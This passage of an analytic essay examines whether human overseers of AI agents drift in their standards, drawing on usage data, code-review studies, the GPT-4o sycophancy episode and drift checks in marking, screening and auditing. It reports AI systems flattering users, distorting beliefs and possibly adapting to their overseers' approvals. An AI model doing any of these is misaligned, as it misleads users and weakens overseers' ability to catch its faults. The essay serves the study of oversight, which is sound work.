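Monitors that check one output at a time are still useful for blatant cases, such as a threat or a plain lie, where overseers should act without waiting for weeks of evidence. The yes-or-no detector that Pi and colleagues tested caught 27 per cent of malicious assistants overall and 52 per cent of those giving financial advice, with hardly any false alarms.

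### From one conversation to many

Every test here that measured a person's beliefs covered a single conversation. Shen and colleagues took the second rating right after the conversation, so their figures include shifts that may have faded by the next day. The delusions study lasted 30 days but had no real user. None of these tests measures how well a monitor would detect drift in an overseer's beliefs over weeks.

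Extrapolating from one conversation to many is risky because adding up predictions does not automatically improve them. If a person's shift in each conversation is unrelated to the shift in the one before, the total predicted shift over 40 conversations would still correlate at only 0.4 with the total actual shift, because the random part of the total grows as fast as the part the monitor can predict. A longer record helps if some people move slightly in the same direction every time and the predictions capture part of that movement.

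Researchers could start testing this with existing data. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains persuasive conversations in which each person talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks and answered questions after each session. A monitor could read all four conversations and predict how much the person's beliefs had changed by the end. The participants were discussing a set topic, not approving anyone's work, so accurate predictions would not show whether the monitor could detect that an overseer had lowered their standard for approval.

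## What records of deployed systems show

Companies that run AI systems have records of people supervising an AI for months as part of their ordinary work, which experiments have not reproduced. In a usage study by Anthropic, the average user of Claude Code, its coding agent, used it for 20 hours a week. Eight weeks at that rate comes to 160 hours, far more than anyone spent in the companionship trial. The records are therefore much closer to real oversight, but they mostly show what people clicked, and people can make the same clicks in very different states of mind.

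### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user switches on auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people's use of this setting changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of them on full auto-approval, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

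The rise in auto-approval could mean that users' standards are eroding, that users have rightly learned to trust the agent, or that they have stopped approving each step and now supervise the job as a whole. Anthropic leans towards the last explanation, which also accounts for the rise in interruptions. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to interrupt it to change anything.

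For the same reason, the extra interruptions are weak evidence that people watch closely. Suppose that all sessions have the same number of turns, and that users interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they auto-approve. If the share of sessions with auto-approval rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5 to 9 per cent, even though users were no more watchful in either mode.

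Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or correct something rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical than Anthropic and interprets the overall figures as showing much more freedom for the agent but not much more intervention.

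If users' standards were eroding, they would probably correct the agent less often for the same work, so the rise in interruptions is mild evidence against erosion. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. If those tasks produce twice as many faults, a user who interrupts twice as often is no stricter than before. A user can also interrupt to complain about speed and then accept a change that has no test.

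The best evidence for warranted trust comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell by 39 per cent, from 5.4 to 3.3. Whether that drop was the right size depends on the starting success rate, which the study does not give. If the rate doubled from 40 to 80 per cent, failures fell by two-thirds, and staff could have intervened even less. If it doubled from 15 to 30 per cent, failures fell by only 18 per cent, so interventions fell faster than failures. The two declines match at a starting rate of about 28 per cent. This comparison is rough because the interventions cover all sessions and the success rate only the hardest tasks, and because Claude judged both difficulty and success.

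Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the increase. This argument seems fairly weak, since people may need weeks to find out what a new model can do.

None of these figures measures how many of the agent's errors users caught. Two people could both auto-approve 40 per cent of their sessions and interrupt 9 per cent of turns, while one stops eight in ten harmful actions and the other stops two. Approval rates have the same problem. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93 per cent approval rate in discussing how people handle agents' permission requests. That rate would be fine if 93 per cent of requests were sound, but worrying if only 80 per cent were.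 Finding out would require requests with known right answers, such as test cases seeded among the real ones.

Supervising the whole job is also hard. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, notes that agents work fast and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread quickly. Anthropic's data on outside developers' agents suggest that people are less involved when the work is more complex. Claude judged that there was some human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes judged that people were involved when they were not.

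### Who is left after 750 sessions

The people with 750 sessions are an unusual group. Anthropic's figures on auto-approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and it published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day.

If cautious people tend to use the agent less or give it up, the average rate of auto-approval will rise with experience even if no user changes their habits. Suppose 80 per cent of new users are cautious and auto-approve 10 per cent of their sessions, while the other 20 per cent are relaxed and auto-approve 60 per cent, for an average of 20 per cent. If all the relaxed users reach 750 sessions but only one in six cautious users does, the average among the remaining users is 40 per cent. This example is extreme, but a milder version could explain part of the rise. The default setting may also contribute, because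 it makes new users approve each action until they find the auto-approve setting.

Records of public code repositories show that such differences between people can be large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Its control period is the first quarter of 2024, before its methods could detect any agent-written changes. Among the most automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the share of changes that another human formally reviewed dropped below 30 per cent, while it stayed near 80 per cent for changes with no sign of AI.

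Roughly 30 points of that 50-point gap existed before the agents did, because the fleet operators' review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024. In a constant set of repositories, their median rate fell only to 40 per cent. This suggests that changes in who was being counted account for about half of the remaining 20 points, which leaves a real decline of about 10 points. For AI-written changes in general, the review rate was typically 8.1 points lower than for other changes, but that difference disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor.

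Anthropic could check for the same effect, because it can link each user's sessions. It would need to publish auto-approval rates for the same people at 50, 200 and 750 sessions. Its later usage study doesn't provide this comparison, because its sample of about 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by following the same developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged into the product per engineer within a year.

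The company reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 per cent carried the company's label for AI-written work. The share that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that twice as much work was passing the same standard of review.

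The inspection had changed a great deal, however.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total volume also rose 3.1-fold, so the number of changes that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

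Reviewers seem to have put in as much effort as before. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number of reviewers rose by half. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers appear to have time for a fixed amount of careful review and to approve the rest without it. Adding reviewers would help with this shortage of time, but might not help if reviewers were instead being persuaded that the rest is fine.

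Reviewers didn't go easier on AI-written work in particular, either. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After June 2025, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the company may have labelled its safer changes as AI-written. But if months of good experience had made reviewers especially trusting of AI, we would expect fewer comments and faster merges.

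The company also caused part of the change when, late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The slowest tenth of carefully reviewed changes took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge, so the company kept up by letting some work bypass human reviewers. Human review can therefore fall because of a policy change, even if every reviewer keeps the same standard.

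Evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than human changes, but changes from four of the five drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. The same project could have more comments on some changes and no review of others.

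### How flat rates can hide a falling standard

A merge rate depends on how good the submitted work is and on how strict the reviewers are. If one change in five is faulty, and reviewers reject half of the faulty changes and none of the sound ones, they merge 90 per cent of all changes, and 11 per cent of what they merge is faulty. If two changes in five are faulty and reviewers reject only a quarter of those, they still merge 90 per cent, but a third of what they merge is faulty.

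Reverts expose this only if someone notices any trouble the merged faults cause later and traces it to the change. Engineers who no longer read most of the code might well notice fewer of its faults. If engineers eventually revert 30 per cent of the merged faults in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, the revert rate is about 3 per cent in both cases. Some faults also take months to appear, and a change merged in April 2026 had hardly any time to fail before the study ended.

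If standards had collapsed, the merge and revert rates would both have stayed flat only if several changes had cancelled out, which would be quite a coincidence. The flat rates are therefore decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. They say the rates don't capture defects, outages or maintainability. A slow decline over years could easily fit these figures.

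The growth in bug fixes is harder to interpret. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The fixes might be for old bugs that engineers finally had time for or for new ones that the agents had introduced, and He and colleagues can't tell which without the company's issue tracker. As an indirect test, they checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. A bug fix in the same repository was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes, but a new feature was also 4.8 points more likely. Developers were busier in general, with no clear sign that they were fixing bugs from the AI-written change.

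### One and a half million conversations, read one at a time

Code review produces clicks, but conversations also contain what people wrote, which sometimes includes what they had come to believe. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort a person's judgement:

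- Reality distortion, where the AI could lead someone to false beliefs. In a severe case it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- Value judgement distortion, where someone hands moral judgements to the AI. A severe case is a user who trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong.
- Action distortion, where the AI makes value-laden decisions for someone or writes their personal messages. In a severe case it does so across many parts of their life.

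One Claude model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and another rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. These ratings measure potential, so a conversation could be rated severe even if the user ignored everything the AI wrote.

Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three at the severe level, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two appeared in more than one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had drafted. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never come back to say so.

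The ratings are approximate. Over 95 per cent were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, compared with under 1 per cent in software development. The low rate for software shows that few programmers were having their delusions confirmed, but that isn't the main worry about overseers. The first stage screened out purely technical work as irrelevant, and the action measure counts technical help as harmless. None of the three scales would register an engineer who stops asking for tests after eight weeks of accurate but uneven progress reports.

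The study can't show what repeated use does, because it examined each conversation in isolation. Severe cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, but the data don't show whether they were spread across many users or concentrated in a few. Suppose everyone has 400 conversations in eight weeks. If the severe cases fall at random, about 26 per cent of users will have at least one. If they all belong to a few people whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076 per cent of users are affected, but each has 400 such conversations, which would be far worse for them. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound, as people act on false beliefs and then have to live with the results. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

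The nearest evidence is indirect. Conversations that showed more reliance on the AI had higher rates of distortion potential and, where that potential existed, more signs of actual harm. However, the same model rated reliance and distortion from the same text, so a conversation that seemed unhealthy overall may have received high scores on every measure. Reality distortion tended to escalate within a conversation, as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. Value judgement and action distortion more often stayed at the same level.

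Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people discussed does not fully explain the increase. But the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Also, as models make fewer simple mistakes, people have fewer ordinary reasons to complain, so troubled conversations make up more of the sample. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

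Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average on all three measures. Where harm had actually occurred, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more approval than average, but those in which users' actions or value judgements had been distorted got much less, and users often expressed regret in them. Approval seems to fall when people notice that something has gone wrong, and someone who has come to believe a falsehood usually hasn't noticed. If a system is trained on approval, these unnoticed errors would be the ones its overseer is least able to correct.

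Sharma and colleagues also used 360 invented prompts, designed to tempt an AI into distorting someone's judgement, to test a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing the answers this model scored highest did not much change how often answers distorted judgement. Training can therefore reduce the bias in raw thumbs-up ratings, though here it did not produce a model that scored distorting answers lower.

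### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. It had trained the new version partly on thumbs-up ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

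In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller explanation OpenAI later published in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

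According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing the changes one at a time did not reveal this, much as monitoring outputs one at a time does not reveal the combined effect of many messages.

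The update as a whole also passed most of its tests. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the new version seemed popular in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users while others kept the old one. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The only dissent came from some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model, who said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

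The A/B test had a proper comparison group, which most of the other records here lack, but its result was still misleading. It measured whether users liked the model, and sycophancy makes people like a model, so a larger or longer test with the same measure might have been just as misleading. The testers used a much cruder method but judged the model better, perhaps because they considered OpenAI's written principles as well as how much they enjoyed using it. They didn't all agree, though, and OpenAI doesn't say how often such hunches are false alarms.

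OpenAI afterwards promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The companionship trial somewhat supports this, since the appeal of a warm model faded over four weeks. But a longer horizon can also strengthen a system's incentive to change the person judging it, as in Carroll and colleagues' model. OpenAI's other changes avoid that risk. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results are good.

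The episode is weak evidence about gradual drift. The change was large enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, but a system that became slightly more agreeable with each update might never attract that kind of attention. Neither account covers whether the change altered anyone's beliefs.

### What the records leave out

None of the records in this section contains all three things we would need to attribute a change in an overseer to an AI system: how she judged work beforehand, how she would have changed without the system, and what she now thinks or can detect, as distinct from what she clicks.

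| Record | Baseline | Comparison group | Measure of the person apart from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code usage | Newer users, not always the same people | None | None |
| He and colleagues | The same company in earlier months | Developers who did not adopt AI, for output only | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Rated conversations from late 2024 | None | Beliefs and regrets that users mention |
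| GPT-4o A/B test | The previous model | Users of the previous model | None |

The comparison group in the study by He and colleagues consisted of 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main tools, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. The rest worked in a company where most new code came from AI, so if they reviewed their colleagues' work, they were exposed to AI-written code as overseers even though they didn't use the tools. The study therefore estimates the effect of AI on each developer's output, but for review it only describes the company-wide trend.

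The lack of data on reviewers themselves matters most for judging their standards. An engineer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing to comment on, or she may not have opened the file. Both appear in the company's records as silent approvals.

Outside researchers can seldom fill these gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that they have to rely on analyses published by AI companies or on public datasets that lean towards casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data, but such data can't show how an overseer would have done on a test she wasn't given.

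## How human judges drift without AI, and how other fields check them

An engineer whose standards slip after eight weeks of working with an AI agent might have become less strict without it. Even without AI, people who judge long runs of similar items, such as exam scripts, luggage X-rays or company accounts, can change how they judge. Several professions have spent decades checking for this. Some give their judges test cases with known right answers, which the records of deployed AI systems lack.

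### Estimates that crept upwards

A well-known experiment on gradual decline is now in serious doubt, although its design suits the question well. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave participants a role like an auditor's. They saw pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount below it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount.

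For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates, all far too high. The table shows how many they approved.

| Study | How approvers earned money | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a jump |
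|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A share of each estimate approved, with a small risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Someone may approve a false estimate without believing it. In the first study, an approver earned 4 per cent of the estimate, or 56 cents on $14, and ran a one-in-ten risk of a $5 fine, which costs 50 cents on average. Approving therefore paid slightly better than rejecting, even for a participant who knew the figure was wrong. The fourth study removed this incentive, and the gap between the groups remained.

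In the second study, participants also made their own estimates after 12 rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. Their own estimates had moved a little over a quarter of the way to $14, so they were probably also approving some figures they doubted.

Gino and Bazerman argue that people partly fail to notice a gradual decline. In the third study, participants who saw the gradual rise decided faster and completed fewer word fragments with words related to cheating. This is indirect evidence at best, since it doesn't show whether anyone noticed their own judgement changing. A sudden jump made people wary only briefly. In the first study, approvals in that group rose from 3 per cent in the round of the jump to 37 per cent five rounds later.

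However, Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he posted about it on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's co-authors report what they know about the data in their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he never had the raw data for any of the four studies. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* reports that journals retracted, or began retracting, four other papers after questions arose about data in studies Gino led. She denies ever falsifying data.

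These figures can't support the claim that overseers are more likely to miss a gradual decline than a sudden one, so anyone who relies on that claim needs other evidence. However, a failed replication does not prove that people notice gradual decline.

### When faults become rare

Standards can also become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent during the session. By the end, they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a constant mixture did not shift in this way.

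In a later study in the series, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the borderline ones. This study comes closer to measuring a standard of approval than the AI companionship trial did, because the students were deciding what to allow, much as an overseer does.

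The students could not easily prevent the shift. It occurred even when Levari and colleagues told them in advance that blue dots would become rarer. It also occurred when the researchers asked students to judge the same dot the same way throughout, and when they offered $10 to each of the five most consistent. The offer of money made the effect about 30 per cent smaller on the study's statistical measure, while the instruction alone did not reduce it. Levari and colleagues don't report asking students whether they noticed the change, but people who expect a shift, try to resist it and still make it probably can't see it happening.

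The two experiments suggest opposite effects. An engineer whose agent gets worse might become more lenient, while one whose agent improves might start rejecting changes she would have passed in week one. Both would happen if people judged each item against recent ones rather than a fixed standard. Levari and colleagues tested this by making blue dots more common, and students then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. In a further study with 37 students, blue dots became less common, and the shift in judgment was about the same size whether the decrease was abrupt or gradual. An agent that submits more bad changes could therefore make each borderline change look more acceptable, even if the rise is sudden.

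A stricter overseer can be as hard to spot in a company's records as a laxer one. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are clearly faulty and another 20 are borderline, and the engineer rejects all the faulty ones and 5 of the borderline ones. Later the agent improves and only 10 of 100 changes are clearly faulty, but she now rejects 15 of the 20 borderline ones. She rejects 25 changes both times, so the rejection rate shows neither the agent's improvement nor her own shift.

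### Feedback can reverse the shift

The students judging dots never learned whether their answers were right, and that lack of feedback matters a great deal. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge dots with and without feedback after every answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent. They registered the plan in advance and analysed data from 51 participants.

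Without feedback, people's idea of blue widened, as in the original study. When they got feedback, it narrowed, so they called fewer dots blue at every shade and missed some of the bluest. A second experiment with 48 people and a range of rounded and bumpy shapes gave broadly similar results. David Levari worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a listing on a site for replication research, invites collaborators for a new replication.

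Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a participant notices only that she is answering "blue" less often. She may suspect that she has become too strict about what counts as blue, and start accepting doubtful dots. With feedback, she sees that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots aren't blue, so she becomes more reluctant to call a dot blue. In both cases, she changes how much evidence she requires before answering "blue", but her ability to tell the colours apart hardly changes.

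Some of this movement is reasonable. Let $p$ be the share of changes that are faulty. An engineer who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes down should reject a change when the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty change than from a sound one by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a sound change}}{\text{cost of passing a faulty one}}.$$

If passing a fault wastes two hours and rejecting a sound change wastes 20 minutes, this factor is 0.67 when one change in five is faulty and 1.5 when one in ten is. An engineer whose agent has become twice as reliable should therefore require stronger evidence before rejecting a change. The risk is that she demands even more evidence than that, or raises her standard when the agent hasn't improved.

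The size of the shift also depends on how rare the faults become. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, covers 62 results on how people's thresholds move when targets are rare. It finds that the shift grows roughly in proportion to the difference in how often targets appear, and that feedback makes the shift larger. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2 to 5 per cent of items were targets. A drop in faults from 20 to 10 per cent would probably have a much smaller effect than a drop from 50 to 2.

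Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, missed more targets when the targets were rare. They also cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners missed more rare matches when given feedback but showed no shift in either direction without it. So the widening that Levari and colleagues found in students may not apply to trained examiners, while the tendency to miss rare targets seems more general.

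This complicates the case for giving an overseer more feedback. Telling the engineer about every failure would correct her estimate of how often the agent fails. But if failures are rare, often hearing that the other changes were sound might also lead her to approve more of the bad ones.

### Harsher markers and weaker candidates

If an exam marker's average falls from 62 to 58 out of 100 over a fortnight, she may have drifted towards harsher marking, or the later scripts may be weaker. The exam board can't tell which from her marks alone.

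One solution is for her to re-mark some of the early scripts at the end. Another is to mix in scripts that senior examiners have already marked, without telling her which they are. These are called seeded cases, which are test items with known right answers placed among someone's ordinary work. Suppose she matched the senior examiners' marks on the seeded scripts in the first week and marked one point below them in the second. Then one point of the four-point fall comes from her marking more harshly, and the other three come from the candidates.

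Marking a script again shows that a marker has changed but doesn't show which mark was better, and she may remember the script. A pre-marked script provides an outside standard, but senior examiners set that standard using their own judgement, and they could also be wrong or drift. For most exam essays, there is no truer answer than that judgement. Code reviewers are easier to check, because an engineer can plant a fault and prove that it makes the software fail.

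Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, measured how common such changes are. Sixteen trained markers used a fixed scoring guide to score writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days, and then scored the first day's work again. For 10 of the 16, severity on the last day differed significantly from severity on the first. That is a lot of change in a week, though statistically significant differences can be too small to alter many results.

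Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, found a different pattern in monitoring data from England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. Markers as a group did not become significantly harsher or more lenient, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time. The two studies are compatible, because a group average can hide individual changes when some markers become harsher and others more lenient.

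Exam boards that mark on screen can present seeded scripts, whose marks have already been agreed, throughout the marking period, so they can find problems before it ends. A supervisor can then stop a marker who strays too far from the agreed marks and have someone else re-mark her recent scripts. This makes those candidates' results more accurate whether or not the marker improves.

A simpler remedy is to estimate each marker's average severity and adjust all her marks by that amount. Congdon and McQueen's results cast doubt on this. A marker who starts the week two points too harsh and ends it two points too lenient has an average error of zero, so the adjustment would leave her marks unchanged and most of them would still be wrong.

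### Artificial weapons in real luggage

Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener may never see one, so her record of real detections is almost useless for measuring her ability. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. After she marks the bag or lets it through, the software shows her whether she caught an artificial threat or missed one.

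The system records the share of artificial threats that each screener catches. That share is much more informative when combined with the share of ordinary bags she flags. Together they give $d'$, which measures how far apart threats and ordinary bags look to her, in standard deviations. The example below shows an invented screener whose catch rate falls by ten points.

| | Artificial threats caught | Ordinary bags flagged | $d'$ |
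|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| June, if she has become more reluctant to flag | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| June, if she has become worse at telling them apart | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |

In the second row she sees threats about as well as before but wants more evidence before she stops a bag. In the third she has lost some of her ability to tell threats from ordinary bags, perhaps because she is tired or looks less carefully. Similarly, an engineer who misses more planted faults may have lowered her standard or come to trust the agent too much. Either would reduce her catch rate, so a test for overseers should also record which fault-free changes they reject and, ideally, why.

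The images arrive during ordinary shifts, so the check runs continually and the screener can't prepare for it. But one person's results build up slowly. After 50 images, a screener who catches 80 per cent on average could easily record anything from 69 to 91 per cent. A manager would need far more images than that to detect a ten-point drop in one person.

Inserted images probably also improve detection, because they make threats less rare, and rarity itself causes misses. In a simulated baggage search that Lyu and colleagues cite, people missed considerably more guns and knives when these appeared in 2 per cent of bags than in half. Lyu and colleagues discuss adding control cases to a radiologist's workload for the same reasons, since the cases would provide immediate feedback and a check on performance. They caution that the extra cases take time and nobody yet knows the effect of giving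 feedback on only a few cases among many.

Another possibility is a short practice session with many targets and full feedback before work begins. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues give this some support, because participants who had feedback first tended to keep the threshold they had learned even after the feedback stopped. But they learned that threshold in a block where targets were rare, so it made them reluctant to flag. Practice with many targets should make people more willing to flag, but the experiments do not show how long this would last on a real shift.

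However, the catch rate can rise without screening getting better, because screeners may come to recognise the look of the artificial images or learn which weapons the library contains. A real bomb may not resemble anything in the library. The catch rate is therefore a reliable measure of how well screeners find the artificial images, but somewhat weaker evidence of how well they find bombs.

### Replacing the auditor

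Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. An auditor who stays for many years has good reason to keep the client happy and may come to see its habits as normal. Regulators mostly address this by limiting how long an auditor can stay, rather than by planting false invoices in real accounts as a test. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company has to hand over after five years. In the European Union, listed companies generally have to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

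Rotation replaces the judge without measuring whether she has drifted. Researchers have to infer audit quality from indirect signs, such as whether a fraud comes to light or whether the auditor warned that a struggling company might fail. They usually get one observation per company per year.

*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared companies that US regulators had cited for fraudulent accounts with companies that they had not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and no more likely when tenure was long. The evidence therefore does not show that long relationships between audit firms and clients are the main danger. New auditors may be easier to deceive because they know less about the business. But companies in trouble may also change auditors more often, which would explain part of the link.

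Results for individual partners are less reassuring. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, found that Australian partners who had led an audit for a long time were less likely to warn that a company might fail. Their clients were also more likely to narrowly meet earnings targets. Long tenure made no difference on another measure, unusual adjustments in the accounts.

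These findings are consistent if most of the knowledge stays with the firm and most of the familiarity with the individual partner. When the partner changes but the firm stays, the personal relationship ends, while the files and most of the team remain. A company overseeing AI could similarly change the engineer who gives final approval and keep the rest of the review team.

Italy provides a more direct test of forced changes, because it began requiring listed companies to change audit firms in the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years. Because the law set the date of the change, this result is hard to attribute to troubled companies choosing to switch auditors. It suggests that losing the previous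 auditor's knowledge of the company harms audits for a while, though it does not show how much worse the audits would have become with no limit on tenure.

The loss also costs money. When the US General Accounting Office studied mandatory rotation in 2003, most large audit firms estimated that the first year of an audit would cost over 20 per cent more than later years, because they would have to learn about the client. Most of the firms opposed rotation, which gave them a reason to estimate high, but a substantial cost is plausible.

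A rough calculation shows when rotation is worth this loss. Suppose a new engineer catches 20 percentage points fewer faults than an experienced one for her first three months, and that every engineer's catch rate then drifts down by one point for each month in the job. A company that replaces its engineer every $T$ months loses, on average,

$$\frac{60}{T} + \frac{T}{2}$$

percentage points of detection. This is lowest when $T$ is about 11 months. If engineers drift half as fast, the best interval is about 15 months. But if drift levels off at five points, as it would if each influence faded steadily, the company does best never to rotate, because every handover costs more than it recovers. Rotating overseers without measuring their drift could therefore make oversight worse.

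### When the work adapts to the judge

Exam candidates don't know who will mark their scripts, so they can't adapt to a marker who has stopped checking spelling. Passengers don't pack their bags to suit a particular screener's habits either, although smugglers do learn which methods work. In both fields, test cases that represent the work today will probably still represent it next month.

Clients adapt to auditors. A finance director learns which questions the auditor asks every year and how large an error has to be before the auditor pursues it, and can arrange doubtful items accordingly. This makes auditing the closest of the three fields to AI oversight. An AI system that learns from its overseer's approvals could adapt similarly without intending to deceive, and much faster, because it gets more frequent feedback. A client gets the result of one audit a year, while the agent in the code-review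 example got 160 decisions in eight weeks.

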